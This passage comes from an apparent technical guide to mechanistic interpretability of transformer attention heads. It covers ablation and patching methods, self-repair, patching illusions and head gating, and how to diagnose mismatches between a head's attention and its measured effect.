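Ablation tests how the network behaves without the head, which requires replacing the head's output with something else. The simplest replacement is zero. Kadem and Zheng trace this practice to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed BERT's heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. But a head's output may have an average that later components depend on, and zeroing the head removes that average too. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

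They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of texts. This removes whatever varies across those texts and keeps whatever is constant, so what the test measures depends on the choice of texts. An average over sentences like the one about Mary and John would still have carried the information that one of the names appears twice, which the model uses to find the answer. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, using one sentence template at a time so that the average preserved the grammatical information at each position.

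Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another real text. The model really does produce this activation, but any single one may be unusual, so an auditor has to average over many. For a claim about a particular piece of information, patching from a matched prompt is usually better than any of the three kinds of ablation, because it leaves everything else about the text unchanged. Mean or resample ablation is better for the broader question of whether the model needs the head at all.

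### Patching the pattern and the values separately

Restoring a head's whole output can show that the head matters, but not whether it matters because of where it attended or because of the information at those positions. To separate these, the auditor saves the head's attention weights and value vectors from the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt three times, once restoring only the weights, once only the values, and once both.

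Let $A_{ij}$ and $v_j$ be the clean attention weights and values, and $A'_{ij}$ and $v'_j$ the corrupted ones. Before the output matrix, restoring the head changes its result at position $i$ by

$$\sum_j (A_{ij} - A'_{ij})\,v'_j \;+\; \sum_j A'_{ij}\,(v_j - v'_j) \;+\; \sum_j (A_{ij} - A'_{ij})(v_j - v'_j)$$

Restoring only the pattern gives the first sum, and restoring only the values gives the second. The third sum appears only when the auditor restores both.

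In an invented case, the logit differences are:

| What the auditor restores | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the corrupted run) | 0 |
| The head's attention pattern | 0.2 |
| The head's values | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.4 |
| Everything (the clean run) | 3.0 |

If the two effects added up, restoring both would give 1.8 rather than 2.4. The extra 0.6 is interaction. Attending to the right position has little effect while that position holds the wrong information, so restoring the pattern adds only 0.2 when the values are corrupted but 0.8 when they are clean. Nonlinear steps in later layers can also contribute to the interaction. Other components account for the gap between 2.4 and 3.0.

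An auditor could fairly report that this head works mainly through its values, and that its attention pattern matters mostly when the values are right. Reporting that the pattern accounts for 0.2 of the 3.0 would omit the condition under which that number holds.

In models with grouped-query attention, the auditor has to replace the values inside one head's weighted sum, because changing the shared value vectors would alter other heads too.

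### Tracing the path

Ordinary patching lets a change spread to every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts it to one route, from a chosen head to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
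2. Run the original again with the chosen head's output taken from the other version and all the other heads held at their original outputs. Record the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original a third time, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. The three copying heads and the two heads that suppress names had the largest effects with the logits as receiver. The researchers then asked which heads affect the copying heads' queries, which determine where the copying heads attend.

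Four heads in the middle layers strongly affected those queries. These are the heads that attend from the last word to the second "John", and Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. Patching their route to the queries shifted the copying heads' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore affect the answer by changing where later heads attend.

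To test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John", its position in the sentence, or both, the researchers wrote sentences in which only one of these changed. Both had an effect, but the position mattered more. They then looked for the source of the position information among the earlier heads that attend from the second "John" to the first one or to the word after it. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When only the name was different, the effect was under 8%. These results identify the information the S-inhibition heads pass on, which is much more specific than showing that the heads are important.

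The final circuit contained 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference. They also searched for groups of heads within the circuit whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst case they found left a gap of 3.09 between the two, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. So the 26 heads are enough to do most of the task, but the full model must have other ways of doing it.

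The circuit can also be used to predict which inputs will make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when "Mary" is repeated as well. After a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". This prediction could have failed, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

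### Comparing with random heads

Removing any eight heads may harm a model, so a drop in performance needs to be compared with the drop from a random removal of the same size. In the Pythia experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, removing the sink heads' connections seemed to do serious damage, but removing the same number of random connections did more.

Each random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, and the auditor should apply the same ablation to both on the same prompts. Suppose the auditor draws 99 random sets, and for three of them ablation does at least as much damage as ablating the chosen set. The formula used for randomised networks then gives $p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04$. The prompts should be different from those used to choose the heads, because the auditor chose heads with large effects and some of those effects will have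 been luck.

A fixed cut-off doesn't replace this comparison. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. With 144 heads and normally distributed noise, six or seven would pass even if none had any effect. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of heads, but from within their circuit, to see whether the circuit and the full model responded alike. That tests whether the circuit is complete, not whether its heads matter more than others.

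### When later components make up the loss

Suppose direct logit attribution shows that a head adds 0.38 to the logit of the right answer. When an auditor removes the head, the logit falls by only 0.08 because changes later in the model add back 0.30, an effect called self-repair. An auditor who looked only at the ablation would consider the head almost irrelevant, while one who looked only at direct logit attribution would consider it nearly five times as important. Both figures are correct, because direct logit attribution measures the head's direct contribution in the intact model and ablation measures the effect of removing it.

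In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate when an attention layer is removed, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person plays, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. MLPs in late layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less. When the removed attention was in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

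McGrath and colleagues saw this effect in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Something else must therefore be able to produce it, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to do this because of dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which in the invented case is $-0.08 - (-0.38) = 0.30$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

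Some of this compensation needs no response from any later head or neuron. If removing the head lowers the scale of the final normalisation from $S$ to $S'$, everything left in the residual stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the right answer has a logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30. A change of 2% in the scale is therefore enough to explain all the compensation in the invented case. (The second term is −0.39 instead of −0.38, so the logit would fall by 0.09.)

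Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation reduced the scale every time, mean ablation 99% of the time, and resampled ablation 91% of the time. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

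It is less clear whether the rest should be called "repair". Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with later ones doing it only if earlier ones haven't. They support this by showing that the backup heads in GPT-2 small started copying names when given the residual stream that the regular copying heads read. But they also note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups. A drop in suppression can also look like repair. For example, L10H7 lowers the score of words the model already predicts, so it has less to suppress once another head is removed.

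An auditor can separate these effects by freezing parts of the model. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues reported doing this in the experiment where Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Sally". To stop the model from repeating it, they had to change what roughly 3% to 10% of the heads read. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start to, but they left this for future work. Ablations with and without frozen patterns are both worth reporting, because the first reveals more about what the chosen heads were doing and the second more about what the model would do without them.

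### Interventions that create the effect they measure

Noise and zero ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally operates. Patching from a real prompt reduces this problem, but the problem can return when the auditor patches only part of an activation. Researchers often patch this way to find the single direction that carries a concept. In distributed alignment search, they train the direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended.

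*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a direction can mislead. In a simplified version of the argument, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts, so this pathway is dormant. Patching the whole activation turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, and the answer stays the same.

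Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The clean activation has a projection of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on $v$ and the corrupted one has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) v = (1, 1)$$

and the activation becomes $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate has moved and the answer changes, although the model never used that coordinate to tell the prompts apart. The patch has converted a difference that nothing reads into a signal that something does.

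Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small. When they patched along a direction in one MLP layer, the direction seemed to carry the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that the layer contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did carry the position and held up in further tests, so they don't object to patching directions in general.

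In a reply published in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can cover even intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra can also be described another way: the component may contain two directions that both carry the information but cancel each other out, and the patch reveals one of them. They think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

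In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a check that doesn't depend on settling this. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the example above, patching along $v$ moves the second coordinate by +1, patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by −1, and patching everything leaves it unchanged.

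Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. In one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer to a film-review task three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect the network produces instead of rewarding larger effects. Deeper inside the network, the excess came mostly from changes in where later heads attended. An auditor who patches a learned direction in a head's output should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole output, and shouldn't treat a larger effect from the direction as stronger evidence.

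### Sorting every head at once

Testing heads one at a time misses how they work together. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead scale each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates jointly to maximize the model's performance on a task while its weights stay fixed. The method needs only example texts, not matched prompts, so it also works for long answers such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

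A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1, which gives $G^+$, and once with a slight pressure towards 0, which gives $G^-$. They then score each head for three roles:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
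| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10, for instance, scores 0.86 for irrelevance, because it goes wherever the pressure pushes it.

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. As expected from their scores, switching off facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, switching off interfering heads made them more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. On tasks about syntax and common sense, about a quarter of heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5, and about 63% to 65% had an irrelevance score that high. On mathematics tasks, the figures were 53% and 39%.

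The labels of individual heads were much less stable than these proportions. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds. Across the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but on the syntax tasks no more than 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten. In mathematics the figure was between 18% and 38%. Their explanation is that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and the fitting selects different sets in different runs. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the other heads were enough to do the task without this one in a particular run. An auditor labeling a head should fit the gates many times and report how often the label recurs.

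The method also doesn't explain what a facilitating head does. A gate scales the head's whole output, so the score can't separate the effect of its attention pattern from that of its values. Nam and colleagues made the results somewhat more specific with a contrastive version, which fits the gates to preserve one way of setting a task and destroy another. They used six simple word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and set each task with either an instruction or ten examples. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

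Gates that suppressed learning from examples reduced accuracy on example prompts to zero for the new task as well, while accuracy on instruction prompts was mostly preserved for three of the six tasks. When gates suppressed instruction-following instead, accuracy on example prompts was mostly preserved for four of the six. For turning singular nouns into plurals, suppressing instruction-following reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. But suppressing learning from examples also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%, so the two abilities seem to share some heads for that task.

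## Diagnosing disagreement between attention and effect

A head's attention pattern sometimes doesn't match its measured effect. A head may attend to the right word but make no difference when removed, or a word that receives almost no attention may still matter. Either measurement can be misleading, so a mismatch calls for another test, and the right test depends on the kind of mismatch.

### Attended but inert

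Some heads consistently attend to the token that seems to matter, but removing them does no more damage than removing random heads. Such a head may write a vector too short to matter, write one that later components don't use for this task, or have a backup that takes over when it is removed. The auditor can check the first possibility by measuring the vector's length. If the vector is long enough to matter, the auditor can corrupt the prompt and restore only this head's output. This often brings back the answer if the head has a backup, but cannot if later components don't use the output.

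Pinier and colleagues found the broadest example in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, while comparing the models' attention heads with human brain activity. The models had to complete word sequences that followed one of eight abstract patterns. For each sequence, a model read three solved examples and then seven words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and had to give the eighth, here "risk".

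People had already done the task with icons instead of words, while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. For each pattern, the team averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after the eyes settled on an icon. They calculated how much the signal differed between each pair of patterns, which gave 28 numbers. An attention head's brain score is the rank correlation between these numbers and the corresponding differences in its output.

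The team also scored each head by its effect. They scrambled the pattern in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For most models, they estimated this with attribution patching. The heads with the highest scores are called function-vector heads, after *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which showed that the summed average outputs of such heads can make a model perform a task without any examples. Brain scores and effect scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

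Of the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with the highest brain scores, nine attended mostly to the symbol that appears only once, such as "risk", and seven to repeated symbols. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads and repetition heads. They averaged each group's attention into a template and ranked every head in all 17 models by its resemblance to each template. Then they zeroed heads from the top of a ranking down and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after zeroing the same number of random heads.

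| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy compared with random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | No more than 0.3 points | Any |

The function-vector ranking had an advantage because the researchers chose those heads by their effect on the same patterns, though they used open-ended questions for the ranking and multiple-choice questions for the ablation. The novelty result is more surprising. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads, about 16% of the model's heads, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads reduced it to below 50%.

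The novelty heads could still be useful even though removing them did less damage than removing a random set. Removing just the top 125 function-vector heads brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. A random set of 800 heads would include about 20 of those 125, and the novelty set probably includes fewer.

In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the answer. Novelty heads and function-vector heads both attended to it, so an attention plot would not have distinguished the two kinds of head. People also looked at this symbol, and on average their gaze matched the attention of the novelty heads better than that of the function-vector heads.

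A smaller experiment in the same study suggests a limit to the main result. The random sets matched the number of heads but not their spread across layers. When the researchers removed 130 strong repetition heads from layers 16 to 35 of Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Removing 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers reduced it by 15 points. This reverses the order in the table, and the loss is nearly twice that from removing the 800 heads that best fit the novelty template. Almost half of all heads count as novelty heads by the researchers' threshold, so it would be odd if none of them mattered. The evidence supports a claim about the top-ranked heads, but not about every head that attends this way.

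In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 948 situations that put someone under pressure to agree. They gave each one to Gemma-2-9B with a system prompt describing either a neutral person or one of three kinds of people-pleaser. Of the 96 attention heads they examined in six layers, L26H12 redistributed its attention the most when the persona changed, but removing it "barely changes" the outputs.

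Jain and colleagues do not quantify that effect, but they do give figures for two heads in layer 30 that they had expected to matter for particular personas. Zeroing either head changed the model's next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of less than 0.00025, compared with 0.012 to 0.018 for the most influential head in layer 22.

They conclude that L26H12's attention moved because the persona was already represented in the residual stream, and that this movement didn't cause the sycophancy. This is plausible, but ablation removes the head's whole output, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shift in attention. An auditor could test that effect by using persona prompts of equal length and replacing the head's attention pattern with the one from the neutral run, while leaving its values unchanged.

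### Heads that cancel each other out

A group of heads can also seem to have no effect because its members push the answer in opposite directions. This may be happening if removing the whole group changes little even though direct logit attribution gives some of its heads large contributions. To check, an auditor should use one set of prompts to sort the heads by whether they help or harm the answer, then remove the helpful and harmful heads separately on another set.

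Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models on prompts containing four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule (such as A when the digits add to more than 7), and a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang looked for heads whose contributions depended on the example labels, and sorted them into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which oppose it.

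In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the eight writers for one family of rules lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25. Removing the six cancellers raised them by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed them. An auditor who tested only the combined group would have missed both effects. Without the cancellers, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, but there were only two possible labels, so the model had started not far above guessing. Cancellation was also much less complete in the larger models.

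The cancellers' attention was also a poor guide to what they used. They attended less than the writers to the example labels and more to commas and spaces, but for 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the contribution came from the examples and the query. Cancellers can also act differently on another task. When Wang tested one group of them on a task about antonyms, the group supported the right answers.

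Cancellation may explain one result in the sycophancy study. Removing heads L22H10 and L22H11 together gave a KL divergence of 0.004, although their separate effects added up to 0.019. We would expect a joint effect far below the sum if the heads partly cancel. Jain and colleagues call such pairs redundant, meaning that each head can replace the other. But if either head were enough, removing one would do little and removing both would do much more, so the joint effect would be larger than the sum. The joint effect should also exceed the sum if both heads push the output in the same direction, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change.

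### Barely attended but important

Sometimes a token receives very little attention from a head but changes the answer when patched. The token's value vector may be unusually large, which can be tested by splitting the head's contribution by source token. Another head that was left out of the attention plot may attend to the token, and repeating the split for every head would find it. The information may also move to a different position first and reach the answer from there. Path patching can find these indirect routes.

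Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found an example in small transformers trained on a problem from number theory. An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The models had to tell these two apart from 128 numbers describing each curve. For a prime $p$, the number at position $p$ is a scaled version of

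$$a_p = p + 1 - (\text{number of points on the curve in arithmetic modulo } p)$$

for most curves. The numbers at composite positions follow from those at the primes. For example, $a_{26} = a_2 a_{13}$.

Konda trained 50 models, which answered correctly about 99% of the time, and studied one in detail. Each model had two layers of four heads, and an extra summary token whose final vector gave the answer. To measure effect, Konda copied the residual stream at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, and calculated how much of the difference in output this restored. The results are averages over 200 pairs of curves.

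| Position | Attention from one first-layer head | Share of the output difference restored |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 47 | Below 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.101 | Below 0.01 |

Position 31 had the largest effect. Position 11 received the most attention of the positions shown, but its effect was not among the ten largest. Konda interprets this as Jain and Wallace's result for text classifiers appearing in a new setting.

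The two columns measure different things, however. The attention comes from one head, but patching replaces everything at a position, which every head can read. Information can also move between positions, so position 31 may affect the summary token indirectly. If the one head were responsible for both effects, a unit of attention to position 31 would need to have at least ten times the effect of a unit of attention to position 13. Other heads or indirect routes seem more likely explanations.

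Patching may also understate the importance of position 11. The number there helps determine the numbers at 22, 33 and eight other multiples of 11, and patching position 11 alone leaves all of these unchanged. Patching position 11 and these multiples together would test this explanation. The explanation can't be complete, because position 13 has eight such multiples and patching it still has a large effect.

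The formula number theorists use to estimate the rank gives another reason to doubt that prime 11 hardly matters. It sums the $a_p$, weighting each prime in proportion to $\log p / p$. Konda recovered the weights that the model's most discriminating neuron gives to the primes, and their ranking was almost the same as the formula's, with a correlation of 0.997. The formula gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. Values of $a_{31}$ tend to be larger than values of $a_{11}$, but not by enough to make up the difference. The patching result for position 11 therefore needs explaining as much as the attention does.

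Attention was a good guide to which kind of position matters. Across the 50 models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to composites. Seven of the ten positions with the largest patching effects were primes, although primes make up only 31 of the 128 positions.

Attention measures can miss a whole head in a similar way. Jain and colleagues single out L30H7 as the head most specific to sycophancy, though none of their six attention measures had flagged it. Their evidence is that zeroing the head's output had 13 to 23 times the effect of replacing it with an average. But this means the average was a good substitute, so the model may need something constant from this head that has little to do with the persona. Patching in the head's output from a matched neutral prompt would be a better test.

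### Right pattern, wrong credit

Removing a group of heads whose attention suits the task can harm the model mostly because some of those heads share a different property. Researchers can test for this by removing the heads that have only the first property, and then removing those that have only the second.

Researchers have disputed which attention heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, a model should continue with "Cairo". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identified induction heads by how they copy repeated sequences and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* later selected heads by their effect. On prompts with examples, these heads attended mostly to the example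 answers, much as induction heads might. But when the researchers gave the model repeated random tokens, several of these heads didn't show the induction pattern.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention pattern on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they gave the model prompts with shuffled example answers, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

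The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads when they kept the top function-vector heads intact. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads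 intact still did substantial damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers. Sparing those heads therefore means removing only induction heads that lack a large effect of that kind. The experiment shows that the induction pattern alone is not enough to identify the heads that matter for learning from examples, but copying may still play a part in how function-vector heads work.

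The choice of metric explains much of the earlier disagreement. The 2022 study measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Long texts repeat themselves, so copying helps a model predict later tokens even when it doesn't help the model learn a new task.

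In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in three new models of about 3 billion parameters and found the same split between the two metrics. One was a standard model, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one was looped, applying a block of layers twice. Removing larger numbers of induction heads harmed learning from examples more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. The relative importance of the two kinds of head therefore depends partly on how developers build the model.

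The definition of induction also matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA instead of a particular sequence of tokens. An auditor who reports whether induction heads drive learning from examples should state which test the heads passed.

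Two groups of heads may do different jobs even when removing either one has the same effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that removing function-vector heads harms translation about as much as removing "concept induction" heads, which copy a word's meaning. The researchers also patched in outputs from another translation prompt. Patching the function-vector heads could change the language of the answer, while patching the concept induction heads changed its meaning.

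### Whether one kind of head develops into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

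Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this second explanation less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for learning from examples.

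*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found substantial turnover among induction heads in three models of about a billion parameters, and some of the strongest heads lost the induction pattern during training. A head that loses this pattern is not necessarily turning into a function-vector head. To support that interpretation, researchers would need to show that former induction heads become function-vector heads more often than comparable heads do.

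Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predicting any token that it could have copied by induction. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. When they instead excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the figure was 93.5%.

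The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it scored 19.5% at the end of training, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against the ordinary model's 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered. These results are the best evidence against the idea that a model must first develop strong induction heads. They don't rule out a smaller role for induction, because the model still had some weak induction heads.

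### How general these cases are

The effects in some of these studies are very small. In the sycophancy study, removing the ten highest-priority heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. In the number-theory model, the most important position restored 3.4% of the output difference, and the top ten restored about 20% if their effects add. When all the effects are this small, small errors can change their ranking, so an auditor should report the uncertainty in each effect before drawing conclusions from it.

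The individual examples were also selected for being extreme. L26H12 had the largest shift in attention among 96 heads, and positions 11 and 31 are among the most discordant of 128. If attention and effect are only loosely related, the head with the largest shift in attention will usually have a less extreme effect. These cases show that large mismatches occur, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how often.

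Zero ablation may have contributed to the novelty result. Pinier and colleagues zeroed heads at every position in the text, and zeroing a head that normally writes short vectors will disturb the model less, whatever the head attends to. Repeating the test with heads replaced by their average outputs, and with random sets of heads matched by layer, would address both this problem and the one with layers. Zero ablation is less likely to have affected the results on function-vector heads and cancellers. Yin and Steinhardt found the same pattern with several kinds of ablation, and in Wang's study the cancellers opposed the correct label whether Wang zeroed them or replaced them with their averages.

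Pattern and effect can also agree. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes synthetic sequences that models learn to predict from earlier repetitions. Zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while zeroing the same number of other heads did little. The name-copying heads in GPT-2 small also write the names they attend to. In both cases, the task requires copying and the heads attend to what the model should copy. Attention is probably a better guide to effect in such tasks than in those where the model has to infer something from the text.

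### Choosing the next test

| What the auditor finds | Likely causes | Test that separates them | Measured case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head attends to the right token, but removing it does little | Short output, unused output, or a backup | Measure the output's length, then restore the head alone in a corrupted run | Novelty heads (Pinier and colleagues); L26H12 (Jain and colleagues) |
| Removing a group does little, but its members have large direct contributions | Opposing effects, or later compensation | Remove helpful and harmful heads separately, with later attention frozen and unfrozen | Writers and cancellers (Wang) |
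| A token gets little attention, but patching it changes the answer | Large value vector, another head, or an indirect route | Split every head's contribution by source token, then patch individual paths | Prime 31 (Konda) |
| Heads with a suitable pattern matter as a group | The effect comes from a correlated property | Remove each kind while sparing the other, using the metric named in the claim | Induction and function-vector heads (Yin and Steinhardt) |
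| Removing either of two groups does equal damage | Same job, or different jobs that the task needs | Patch each group from another prompt and see what changes in the answer | Language and meaning in translation (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*) |

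## Applying the same test to neurons and learned features

Many claims about a model's internals concern MLP neurons or the learned features that a trained dictionary extracts from the model's activations. These units have no attention pattern to plot, and usually come with a short label instead, such as "references to political events". Most labels describe only what activates the unit.

Like a head, a neuron has an input side and an output side. It computes its activation, a single number $m$, from the residual stream and adds $m\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector in the model's weights. Reversing $w$, like reversing a head's output weights, would change what the neuron writes but not a label based on its activations. Similarly, in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most common kind of dictionary, the encoder weights determine how active each feature is, and the decoder weights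 hold the direction that the feature represents.

### Labels from the strongest activations

To label a unit, researchers usually run the model on a large dataset, collect the passages where the unit was most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced an automated version in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. The resulting label is evidence about what activates the unit, and it depends on which texts the researchers used.

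In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated selected neurons in BERT's final layer. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear pattern, but its apparent meaning changed with the dataset. For example, a hypothetical neuron that responds to numbered lists could look like a cooking neuron in a collection of recipes and a sports neuron in a collection of match reports. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrow range of English in any one dataset, and they advised researchers to use several datasets.

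A dataset may also contain none of the inputs that activate a unit. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that up to 29% of the features in some SAEs for Gemma-2 were "dead", meaning that nothing in the dataset had activated them. The researchers then wrote prompts using the tokens that these features would promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tested in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLPs. Most of the successful prompts contained just one token after the beginning-of-text marker. Such prompts are very unusual, so the features they activated may still do nothing on ordinary text.

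### Labels from the output

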